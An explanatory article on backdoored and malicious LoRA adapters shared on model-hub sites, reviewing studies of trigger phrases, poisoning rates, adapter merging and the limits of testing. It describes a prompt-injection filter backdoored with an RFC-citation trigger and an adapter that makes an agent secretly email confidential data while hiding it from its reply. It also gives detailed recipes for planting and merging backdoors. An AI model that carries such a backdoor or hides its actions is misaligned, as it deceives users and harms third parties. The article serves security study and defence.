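# Malicious low-rank adapters on model-sharing sites

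## What an adapter is and how it is shared

A low-rank adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves. Most people call it a LoRA, after low-rank adaptation, the training method that produces it. The large model, called the base model, may be a language model or an image generator. An adapter works only when a user loads it on top of the base model. It can, for example, improve the model's answers to medical questions or make it draw everything in the style of one cartoonist. People publish adapters mainly on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation.

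A malicious adapter may deceive the person who installs it, for example by slanting the model's answers on one subject. Other adapters work as described but harm someone else, such as a woman whose face the adapter reproduces without her consent. The installer cannot tell what an adapter does by reading the file, because it contains only a few million numbers with no individual meaning.

### The weight update

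Both kinds of model are neural networks, which consist largely of grids of numbers called weight matrices. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a weight matrix, W. The resulting list, Wx, goes through some other arithmetic and then to the next layer. The numbers in the matrices, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Training adjusts them over many examples until the output improves. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, using a smaller and narrower set of examples.

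Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so it leaves its owner with a second full-size model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed something cheaper. They left W alone and trained a separate weight update, ΔW, to add to it, and they required ΔW to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted matrix is then

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and it is divided by r so the trainer doesn't have to retune other settings whenever the rank changes. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

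The rank r limits what the update can do. Multiplying x by A reduces the input to r numbers, however long it is, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a small r is enough for fine-tuning. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined public adapters for seven widely used language models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of the adapters modified all seven main matrices in each of the model's repeated blocks. For a base model with eight billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 MiB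 (about 168 megabytes), while the base model takes up around 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Training an adapter also takes less hardware than full fine-tuning, though the reduction is smaller than for file size. The base model still has to be held in memory, because every training example passes through it. But the software also stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, to record which way to move it, and an adapter has far fewer weights to adjust. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, while the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, whereas training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. So someone with the hardware to run a model has nearly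 enough to train an adapter for it. The software is also easy to adapt. In an example from *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), switching a training script to LoRA takes two additional commands.

### Loading, switching, scaling and merging

For language models, an adapter usually comes as a file of weights and a short configuration file. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for its widely used Transformers software, a single command reads the base model's name from the configuration file, fetches that model, and attaches the adapter. Users can keep several adapters in memory and switch between them, or turn them all off to return to the plain base model. A running server can also overwrite a loaded adapter with another.

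An update is a set of differences from one particular W, so it makes sense only when added to that W. People often apply adapters to the wrong model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested 80 random public adapters, 40 from each of two model families, on the base model the audit had declared for each family, and six passed. Most failures across the wider audit were mismatches, such as an adapter for one version of a model being applied to another, and many of those adapters worked well on the model their makers intended. Odd output from a new adapter is therefore weak evidence that it is malicious.

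Image adapters come with a strength control. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the equivalent documentation for image generators, describes a scale s that multiplies the whole update:

W' = W + s(α/r)BA

The user gets the base model when the adapter's strength is set to 0, the full adapter at 1, and a diluted version of the style in between. Many image adapters also have an openly stated activation word that makes the adapter produce its subject or style. In one of the documentation's examples, a prompt ending in "by Feng Zikai" activates an adapter of that name.

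Because updates are just matrices of the same shape, a user can add several of them to the same W:

W' = W + s₁(α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + s₂(α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

This is called merging. The same documentation merges the Feng Zikai adapter, at a scale of 0.8, with one that imitates furniture assembly instructions, at 0.7. The resulting behaviour may be complicated even though the arithmetic is simple, because each altered layer's output feeds into the next. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested automatic methods for choosing the scales, using 958 adapters that other people had uploaded for one language model. Merging could improve on the base model, but it offered little benefit over training a new adapter on the same data. The choice of adapters hardly mattered, and adapters made of random numbers worked about as well.

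A user can also merge even a single adapter into the base model by adding its update, BA, to the model's weights. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA undoes the change. However, someone who receives only the merged file has a full-size model with no visible adapter and no copy of BA. They could recover the total update by subtracting a clean copy of the base model, but if several adapters were merged, they could not tell from the total alone what each one contributed.

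Companies that serve many customers tend to have a reason to keep adapters separate. A merged model needs a full copy of the weights for one adapter, as Kliukovkin explains, while unmerged adapters can all use the same copy of W, with BAx computed separately. In the example above, computing BAx adds 131,072 multiplications per matrix for each word or word fragment to the 16.8 million already required.

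### How many adapters people share

Hugging Face (2026) reported having 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Counts of adapters are rougher. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) reported over 10,000 in January 2024 in *PEFTGuard*. Kliukovkin cites a later snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, and Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 of "hundreds of thousands". The counting methods surely differ, but it seems safe to say that the number of adapters grew more than tenfold in about two years. Nearly all of them are low-rank adapters. In its June 2026 post *Beyond LoRA*, Hugging Face examined 20,834 model descriptions that named exactly one adapter technique, and 98.4% of them named LoRA.

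Adapters are at least as common in image generation. In the same post, 7,111 of 10,000 files sampled from an image-model site were LoRAs. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of 221,304 items published on Civitai, which include adapters and other kinds of model. *Customization under Fire* (2026) gives a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai per month, from a case study by Runpod, a cloud-computing company. That figure counts training runs, many of which may never lead to a public upload.

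Some adapters are used far more than others. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin found 8,530 adapter repositories for the seven language models in the census, and among those with usable configuration files, 1% of adapters had received 30% of the previous month's downloads. A malicious adapter could therefore reach almost nobody, even after a long time on a site, or become popular and reach many people. Few requests combine adapters, at least in the one commercial image service that *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) measured, where 20.7% of requests used one adapter and 1.6% used several.

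### Backdoors and triggers

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a deceptive adapter. Somebody publishes an adapter that is good at answering healthcare questions, but it makes the model name one particular drug brand whenever a question mentions a specific symptom. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the symptom is its trigger. Patients will mention the symptom without knowing that it matters. The trigger could also be an odd string of letters that only the attacker would use.

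Researchers measure how well a backdoor works with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester asks the medical model 200 questions that mention the symptom and 1,000 that do not. If the model names the brand in 190 of the 200, the attack success rate is 95%. If it answers 820 of the 1,000 correctly, clean accuracy is 82%. Testers need to compare both figures with those of an adapter without the backdoor. If the brand is a standard treatment, for example, that adapter might name it 40 times out of 200 anyway.

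The attacker wants both the adapter's score on its advertised task and its attack success rate to be high. Sun and colleagues point out that nobody will download an adapter that does its advertised job badly, and experiments have repeatedly produced adapters that score high on both measures. A good score on an ordinary medical test therefore does not show that an adapter is safe if the trigger symptom is absent from the test. The installer cannot measure the attack success rate either, because that requires questions containing the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

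An image adapter's activation word works much like a backdoor trigger, because in both cases training has tied a word to a behaviour. The difference is that the uploader lists the activation word on the download page.

### Three kinds of danger

People use "malicious adapter" for things that have little in common beyond the file type. One is ordinary malware. Some older formats for storing weights allow a file to run code when the user's software opens it, which puts the user's computer and passwords at risk. The attack works even if the weights are useless.

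Hidden behaviour in the weights is a separate problem. The file can contain only numbers, with no malware for a virus scanner to find, and still cause harm through what the model later writes or does. That harm falls on the installer and the people the installer serves, such as the patient in the medical example who asked about a symptom and may never have heard of adapters.

Other adapters are openly offered for a harmful purpose. A refusal-removing adapter stops a base model from declining harmful requests, and a likeness adapter reproduces the appearance of a real person. These adapters do what the installer expects, and the people harmed are third parties, such as the person depicted or someone hurt by what the model helped a user do. Searching the file for a secret trigger doesn't address this harm. The relevant questions are whether a site should host the file and who is legally responsible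 for it.

A single file can belong to more than one group. For example, an attacker could put a backdoor into a refusal-removing adapter to target the people who look for one. An uploader may also hide an adapter's purpose from the site without deceiving the people who install it. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* notes that moderation still relies heavily on what uploaders supply (descriptions, tags, sample images), which gives the uploader of a likeness adapter a motive to describe it vaguely even if every intended user knows what it is for.

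### Why a verified base model is not enough

A careful company might download its base model from the original developer, confirm that the file is authentic, and study the developer's safety tests. These checks apply only to the base weights, W, but once an adapter is loaded, the model uses the untested weights W + (α/r)BA.

A low rank limits the update only loosely, so tests of the original model may not carry over once the adapter is added. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded their capacity. Even at rank 1, an adapter for an eight-billion-weight model has about three million numbers, and learning to name one brand in response to one symptom is a very small task by comparison.

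Inspecting the adapter's numbers by eye does not help either, partly because two files can differ in practically every number and still produce the same model. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. Statistical methods can reveal more than inspection by eye, but they have to work on something other than the raw entries.

In September 2026, the software company Red Hat published a reproduction of an attack by the security researchers originsec. The base model was very small, with half a billion weights, and had access to a dummy email tool that wrote to a local file. The 35-megabyte adapter posed as an assistant for pharmaceutical research. Without the adapter, the model leaked nothing on any of four test prompts. With it, the model still emailed a colleague correctly and answered a public question, but on the two prompts that contained confidential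 drug data, it also sent the data to an outside address and didn't mention this in its visible reply. Four prompts on a tiny model are far too few to show how often such an attack would succeed, and Red Hat sells products meant to stop it. But the test does show that an adapter can make a model leak data while the base model's weights stay the same, so checking those weights could not have distinguished the leaking assistant from the safe one.

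## A backdoored adapter for detecting prompt injection

Many applications feed text from strangers into a language model along with their own instructions. A shop's chatbot, for example, reads the shop's rules and the customer's message as one continuous text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing a message that the model treats as new instructions, such as to ignore the shop's rules and reveal another customer's address.

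One defence is a filter, usually a smaller model that reads each prompt first and labels it as an attack or harmless. *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, a guide from the software company deepset, recommends a filter as an extra layer of security but warns that some attacks may still get through. An adapter can turn a general-purpose language model into such a filter, and people already share adapters that do this. One on Hugging Face makes a small Qwen model check text before an AI agent reads it.

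Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built malicious adapters of this kind. In the scenario, a developer downloads the adapter, tests it, and puts it in front of a chatbot, where it catches attacks as advertised. But its maker knows a secret phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", that makes the adapter label any attack beginning with it as harmless. RFCs are numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet, so the phrase would look unremarkable in a message to a technical helpdesk. The chatbot might still resist the attack on its own, but the developer has lost a layer of protection without knowing it.

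### How many poisoned examples it takes

Lelle used deepset's public data set of 263 injections and 399 legitimate prompts, with 546 of the 662 prompts for training and 116 for testing. The base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has 1.5 billion weights, and the adapters had rank 16. To plant the backdoor, Lelle poisoned the training data by putting the secret phrase in front of a few injections and labelling them harmless. To measure the attack success rate, Lelle put the same phrase in front of the 60 injections in the test set and counted how many the adapter let through.

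The table gives the attack success rate for this model and for a larger one from the same family. The 1.5B figures come from single training runs, while the 7B figures for up to 15 poisoned examples are averages over three or four runs.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 15 | 25% | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Over repeated runs on the 1.5B model, the average rose steeply, from 46% with 18 poisoned examples to 69% with 22 and 92% with 23 (about 4% of the training data). In the middle of this range the outcome depended heavily on chance, as some random choices of 22 injections produced a working backdoor and others did not.

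The exact number of poisoned examples matters less when the attacker makes the adapter, because they control all of its training. They can poison as many examples as they like and check that the trigger works before publishing. A small number is more of a concern when the attacker can only slip examples into someone else's data, because an honest developer might then publish a backdoored adapter without knowing.

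Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, studied an attacker in that position, such as a contractor who supplies training data. Their poisoned examples were harmful requests that ended with a trigger word, each paired with the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers, yet the Llama models fine-tuned on it answered other harmful requests that contained the trigger. The effect levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 10,000, so adding more clean data within that range would not have protected the developer.

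### Why accuracy tests miss it

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, or roughly 110 to 112 of the 116 test prompts, however many examples Lelle poisoned. The adapter whose backdoor worked every time scored 95.7%. In a later experiment with a different trigger, a clean adapter had the lowest score of all, 94.0%. A developer who chose between those adapters by accuracy could easily have picked a backdoored one.

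Without the trigger, the adapters caught between 91% and 96% of injections, so the overall score didn't mask a weakness at catching attacks. As in the medical example, the ordinary test doesn't include the trigger, and a test set a hundred times larger would have the same problem.

The clean training examples help keep the backdoor hidden. Most of the injections in the training data have no secret phrase and are labelled correctly, so the phrase is the only consistent difference between the injections the adapter learns to catch and those it learns to let through. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. Adding the patch to other digits, which the experimenters had never poisoned, caused errors only when the training data also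 included clean examples of 0 to 4. A plausible reason is that without those examples the network could fit the data by labelling every 0 to 4 as a 7 and ignoring the patch.

Lelle is the study's only author, but a separate group has found much the same thing on a larger scale. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes about 800 backdoored models that the group built, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some were safety classifiers that changed their answer from "unsafe" to "safe" when a harmful prompt contained "pls". Attack success rates were high, and performance on ordinary tasks barely fell. But some of the backdoored models had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness, and models became easier to talk into harmful answers even without the trigger, so an attacker can't count on every standard test coming out normal.

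Lelle's task is also easy to corrupt, because the backdoor only has to change one label to another. The results don't show how many examples it would take to corrupt a harder task, such as writing a convincing false report. The data are also poor. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a security company's review, puts the deepset collection in its "use with caution" group, calling it fairly small, with injections that mostly try to provoke politically biased statements. Some labels are doubtful too. In rows displayed on Hugging Face, the request "generate c++" is labeled as an injection. An adapter that scores 95% on this test may do much worse against real attackers, even with no backdoor. The comparison between clean and poisoned adapters still holds, since both were tested on the same data.

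### What sets off the backdoor

The adapter had become sensitive to "RFC" followed by a number, and the rest of the phrase it was trained on hardly mattered. Lelle tried 42 different phrases in front of the test injections. On the 1.5B model with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations with a section number worked 96% of the time, and RFC citations without one worked 90% of the time. Changes to capital letters or spacing made no difference. Similar citations of other technical authorities, such as the international standards body ISO or the software-security project OWASP, worked only 17% of the time, and a section number alone worked 5%.

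The backdoor responded broadly to RFC citations only as it became reliable. With 15 poisoned examples, the exact phrase triggered it 25% of the time and other RFC citations 16%. With 25 examples, those rates rose to 100% and 92%.

Lelle then trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, on the same poisoned data. In the two runs where the backdoor worked well, the important word was "per". Phrases that began with the lowercase word "per" worked about 90% of the time or more, whatever followed, while phrases that began with something else worked 6% to 10% of the time. The original trigger in capitals almost never worked, though it was fully effective on Qwen. A meaningless phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 85% to 90% of the time. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which can be shorter than a word, and Llama's first token for "perfunctory" is "per".

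Lelle also trained Qwen adapters on a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average over three runs, and RFC citations now had almost no effect. In one of these adapters, the full phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing the code at the end or replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered this only to 78%, but capital letters lowered it to 42%. The adapter apparently responded to a combination of several words rather than to any single one.

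Some of this follows from the arithmetic of training. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of image adapters, gives an approximation for the weight update that builds up from poisoned examples:

ΔW ≈ −η Σ δᵢ(h + εᵢ)ᵀ

Here η is the size of each training step, and δᵢ is the correction that example i calls for. The list of numbers h represents the trigger token inside the model, and εᵢ is the part that varies with the surrounding text. Because h is the same in every poisoned example, its effect accumulates, while the varying parts tend to cancel out. If the model later meets a token represented by x, the update changes the output by roughly

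ΔWx ≈ −η(Σ δᵢ)(hᵀx)

The last factor, hᵀx, is a scalar that measures how closely x aligns with h. A token that the base model represents much like the trigger will therefore produce a similar response. Because two base models represent the same words differently, an attacker could train an adapter for each on identical data and get backdoors that respond to different ranges of tokens.

The formula doesn't explain why the Qwen model learned "RFC" as its trigger and the Llama model learned "per", since both words appear in every poisoned example. Lelle suspects that a trigger containing one rare word tends to get reduced to that word. That would fit the Qwen results but not the Llama results, where the trigger was reduced to a very common word instead of the rare one. In comments posted after publication, Lelle reported that a 14-billion-weight Qwen model also learned "RFC", and acknowledged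 having no clean explanation.

Someone checking a download could probably expose the first Qwen backdoor with any RFC citation, even if they didn't know the exact phrase. To expose the second, they would have to come close to guessing the phrase.

### Rank and model size

A lower rank leaves an adapter less room to learn. With 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model, the backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8, and every time at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A low rank may still not protect users, because Lelle kept the length of training fixed, and the rank 8 adapters may have needed only longer training or more poisoned examples. The attacker also chooses the rank, and 16, which was enough here, is the median among the public language-model adapters that Kliukovkin counted.

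The larger Qwen model was easier to backdoor. With only 10 poisoned examples, the attack success rate on the 7B model averaged 85%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than on the small model. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with one billion and eight billion weights needed about the same number of poisoned examples. The two studies used different tasks and model families, and Lelle mainly compared two sizes, so the results are too limited to conclude that bigger models are generally more vulnerable, though neither study gives evidence that they are safer.

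The results also varied between training runs. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 poisoned examples produced two strong backdoors and one that worked less than a third of the time. An attacker can deal with this by training several adapters and publishing the best.

### Where the backdoor acts inside the model

Lelle also looked for the part of the model that carries the backdoor. Each of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's 28 layers consists mainly of an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The adapter modifies weight matrices in both.

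The experiment used activation patching. Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injections that began with the trigger and saved the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter on the same prompts and replaced the outputs from the same matrices with the saved ones. If the attack then failed, the replaced outputs were necessary for it. Lelle repeated this for every group of four neighbouring layers and for three types of matrix.

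Before any replacement, the backdoored adapter let 22 of the 30 injections through. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to one. Replacing those of another feed-forward matrix reduced it to three at best, in layers 17 to 20. Replacing the outputs of the only attention matrix tested had a much weaker effect, and at least 14 injections still got through whichever layers Lelle chose. The backdoor therefore seems to depend mostly on the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers. In an earlier version of the study, Lelle had pointed to a different feed-forward matrix because poisoning had changed its weights the most, but dropped that explanation after the patching results.

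However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one clean and one backdoored adapter, and three of the four attention matrices in each layer went untested. Lelle describes the attention matrix as uninvolved, but a fall from 22 to 14 suggests some involvement. The gap between the 22 out of 30 here and the 100% success rate on the full test set is also unexplained. Lelle attributes it partly to the smaller sample, but that can't be the reason if the 30 prompts came from the same 60 that had all got through before.

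Lelle's Hugging Face profile links to the backdoored adapters and poisoned data, which are openly described as such, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. Patching requires both the trigger and a clean adapter for comparison, so someone who has only downloaded a suspicious adapter can't do it.

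## Backdoors in combined adapters

Lelle trained the useful skill and the backdoor together, so an attacker who copied that method would have to repeat the training for every new adapter. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid this by training an adapter that held only a backdoor and then merging it with adapters that had useful skills. Merging needs no further training, and the result is a single file that anyone could upload like an ordinary adapter.

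### One backdoor, many adapters

The useful adapters answered commonsense questions or medical exam questions, or wrote short Python programs. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse harmless requests. Their triggers were short phrases such as "BadMagic". The table gives averages over the three backdoors and over five kinds of useful adapter, which differed in the set of weight matrices they altered.

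| Task | Base model | Score of useful adapter alone | Score after adding the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Programming | Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

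Llama with no adapter got 70.4% of the commonsense questions right, so the backdoored adapters were still a large improvement and a user would have good reason to keep one. In a separate test, an adapter that imitated a television character lost less than one point of its role-play score, and the backdoor worked 96% of the time. Programming scores fell far more, by a fifth on Llama and more than two fifths on Mistral, and a user who knew the original adapter's score would probably notice.

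Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also trained the useful adapters themselves instead of downloading popular ones, so it is less certain how well the method works on the varied adapters that people share.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attack on two smaller models, using the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. On a Qwen model with four billion weights, the refusal rate on 99 test requests fell from about 98% to about 10%, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by only one point. The attack success rate was higher on a Llama model with three billion weights, at 95% to 96%, but that model had refused at most 2% of the requests before the merge, so the backdoor can explain very little of that rate.

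The same problem may inflate the Llama averages in the table, since one of the three backdoors is of this type, but it can't explain all of them. When Liu and colleagues merged the other two backdoors with one common kind of commonsense adapter, the model insulted the user on 93.5% of triggered inputs and refused harmless requests on 96%, and an ordinary model does neither. Those two backdoors also activated only about 4% of the time when a prompt contained just part of the trigger.

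The replication by Li and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. They first trained the backdoor adapter on the same commonsense data as the useful one, which would help preserve accuracy. They also don't report how often the merged model refuses requests without the trigger, so their results don't rule out that the merge stopped the model from refusing anything, which a single adapter can do without a backdoor.

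### Why a skill and a backdoor can coexist

Call the useful update ΔW₁ and the backdoor update ΔW₂. After merging, a layer that receives the input x computes

W'x = Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) proposes a defence for merged image-recognition models and likewise splits a merged update into a clean part and a backdoor part. The useful skill survives on an ordinary medical question if ΔW₂x is close to zero. The backdoor works on a question with the trigger if ΔW₂x is large and ΔW₁x doesn't cancel it.

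A low rank makes the first condition easier to meet. ΔW₂x equals B₂(A₂x), and A₂x depends only on the part of x that lies along r directions. If r is 16 and x is a 4,096-dimensional vector pointing in a random direction, that part makes up on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of x. Real inputs aren't random, and two tasks in the same language surely share some directions, so the true overlap could be much larger. But training can reduce it. *Palette* (2026), a system for relaxing a model's refusals in chosen subject areas, trains each adapter to change almost nothing outside its own subject. Users can then combine the adapters by adding them.

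The skill and the backdoor may also depend on different matrices. The first sign of this came from the 2024 preprint with the drug-brand example, an early version of the same project. Liu and colleagues put a backdoor into a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B that made the model mention Amazon in 92.5% of its answers about OpenAI. When they removed the adapter's feed-forward updates and kept its attention updates, the rate fell to 35%, while the mathematics score went from 29.9% to 30.5%. The full adapter had raised that score from only 27.7%, so there was little improvement to lose.

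In later experiments, removing the feed-forward updates from a backdoor adapter for Llama 3.1 8B cut its attack success rate from 100% to zero, while other removals made no difference. Lelle's patching experiment also pointed to the feed-forward matrices. For the merges in the table, Liu and colleagues therefore trained a backdoor adapter that altered only those matrices. If the useful adapter alters only attention matrices, the two adapters never change the same matrix.

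This separation can't be the whole reason the attack works, although Li and colleagues give it as the reason. Merging the backdoor with commonsense adapters that alter both attention and feed-forward matrices still left a score of 87.1% and an attack success rate of 95%. Of the 796 low-rank adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama 3.1 8B in May 2025, 558 altered both.

The worst interference occurred when the useful adapter and the backdoor altered different matrices. Some of the useful adapters altered only two of the attention matrices, which help determine how much weight each token gives to the others. When Liu and colleagues merged these adapters with the backdoor for refusing harmless requests, the commonsense score fell from 86.7% to 57.6%, well below the base model's score. Updates to separate matrices can still interfere because the output of one matrix becomes part of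 the input to the next. The model may also have begun to refuse ordinary questions. The adapters that altered only two matrices account for most of the fall in Llama's commonsense average, as the other four kinds averaged 87.1% after merging.

Overlap matters in other cases. When the backdoor adapter altered the same matrices as the useful one, the average attack success rate on the commonsense adapters was only 55%. If ΔW₁x and ΔW₂x are both large, the outcome depends on their directions, and they can partly cancel. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) counts two adapters as free of interference when the inner product of their outputs is zero. Its method achieves this by letting only one adapter at a time change each number in the output.

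The method of merging can add interference of its own. Adding the thin matrices first and multiplying them afterwards gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter, and nobody trained the model with them. When adapters were merged this way in the 2024 preprint, the Amazon backdoor still worked 90% of the time, but another backdoor, which made answers about Joe Biden negative, lost nearly half its effect. The 2025 experiments used the exact sum, without the extra terms.

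Adapters without backdoors also interfere with one another. *Audit Before You Merge* combined four public adapters that had passed its checks, and the merged model lost 10.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 18.3 on programming. Halving the strength of the updates removed the loss, to within the margin of error. The same change would weaken a backdoor in a merged model but not remove it. In a test by Liu and colleagues, halving both updates lowered the attack success rate from 91% to 67%, and the commonsense score rose slightly.

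Adding another adapter as an antidote has worked poorly. Liu and colleagues tried one that other researchers had trained to make models safer, and the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% on the medical adapters and to 98.5% on the programming ones. In the 2024 preprint, they had trained an antidote on harmless examples containing the trigger, which a user wouldn't know. Even so, the first version only reduced the Amazon backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data reduced it further but did not eliminate the backdoor.

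### Borrowed skills and reputation

Few people would download an entire language model from a stranger when well-known companies offer tested ones. Liu and colleagues argue that people are more willing to download a stranger's adapter, because adapters are small, easy to swap and often come from unknown uploaders anyway. An attacker still needs to offer something useful, and can do so by merging a malicious adapter with a useful one that someone else made.

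Suppose an attacker wants backdoored versions of 100 popular adapters. Training each skill together with the backdoor would take 100 training runs and suitable data for all 100 tasks, including data the original makers may never have published. With merging, the attacker trains one backdoor adapter and adds it to each of the 100. Liu and colleagues spent less than a dollar on one step in preparing the backdoor data, and they needed to do it only once.

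Training a commonsense adapter and its backdoor together gave a score of 87.4% and an attack success rate of 99.7%, both better than merging. Continuing to train a finished adapter on backdoor data gave a much lower average score of 41.3%. Joint training would be the better choice for an attacker with one valuable target. Merging suits an attacker who wants to reach many small audiences, such as the fans of hundreds of different role-play characters.

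An attacker can also use the original adapter's reputation by presenting the merged file as an improved version of a popular adapter, naming the original, and citing its test results, which may still be roughly true. The original's download count and its maker's account history don't transfer to the new page, so the copy has to attract its own users. Liu and colleagues measured how well the merged adapters worked but didn't study how many people would download them.

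Many users merge adapters themselves, and a trusted user may unknowingly include a backdoored adapter and publish the result. In the 2024 preprint, merging the backdoored mathematics adapter with a clean programming adapter left the Amazon backdoor working 80% of the time. When the programming adapter was backdoored instead, the backdoor worked 55% of the time. The attacker needs no access to the other adapters and no control over how the user merges them.

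Copying also leaves evidence. An investigator who knows which adapter the attacker copied, and has the original, can subtract its update from the copy's. If the attacker added the backdoor at full strength, the remainder is the backdoor's update, ΔW₂. An honest improvement would also leave a remainder, so finding one doesn't prove malice, but the investigator then has much less to examine.

Makers might also try to stop others from merging their adapters. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a method meant to produce adapters that work alone but perform worse when merged. When the researchers applied an earlier protection method, PaRaMS, to adapters, the merged models kept most of their performance. Even a method that worked would protect only makers who chose to use it, and it would block honest merging as well as malicious merging.

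### Testing combinations

Testing adapters one at a time cannot rule out problems that appear only when a user combines them. As Ding found in *Colluding LoRA* (2026), adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together. A sharing site that wanted to check for this would soon have too many combinations to test. With 10,000 adapters for one base model, there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

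10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6 = 166,616,670,000 triples

or about 167 billion triples. At ten minutes per test, one computer would need about 950 years for the pairs and more than three million years for the triples. Each combination can also behave differently at different strengths, which the count ignores.

The numbers may be smaller for a single base model. The 796 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama 3.1 8B make 316,410 pairs, which a company with 1,000 suitable machines could test in a little over two days. The same machines would take about a year and seven months to test the 83.7 million triples, and every new upload would add hundreds of thousands more triples.

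A user has a much easier job because they need to test only the combination they load. Someone who always runs the same three adapters at the same strengths has one set-up to check. If it fails, they can run three more tests, each with one adapter removed, to see whether the problem goes away. They should repeat the test whenever they change an adapter, its strength or the base model.

This works less well if the combination keeps changing. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a system that selects 20 adapters afresh for each input and weights them by how relevant they seem. Even a pool of 100 adapters contains about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20. The operator can test a sample of inputs, but a later input may lead the system to select a set that nobody has tested.

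Testing a fixed combination of adapters can reveal lost skills, such as the fall in programming scores, and unsafe behaviour that occurs often enough on ordinary prompts. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, a random sample of n user prompts will miss the problem with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate and 300 prompts, that probability is about 5%.

This calculation fails when the trigger is secret, because the sample may not include any prompts that contain it. Someone who downloads one of the merged files from *LoRATK* gets a single adapter, so testing the combination means running the same kind of test that Lelle's backdoored adapter passed.

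## Backdoored adapters in AI agents that use tools

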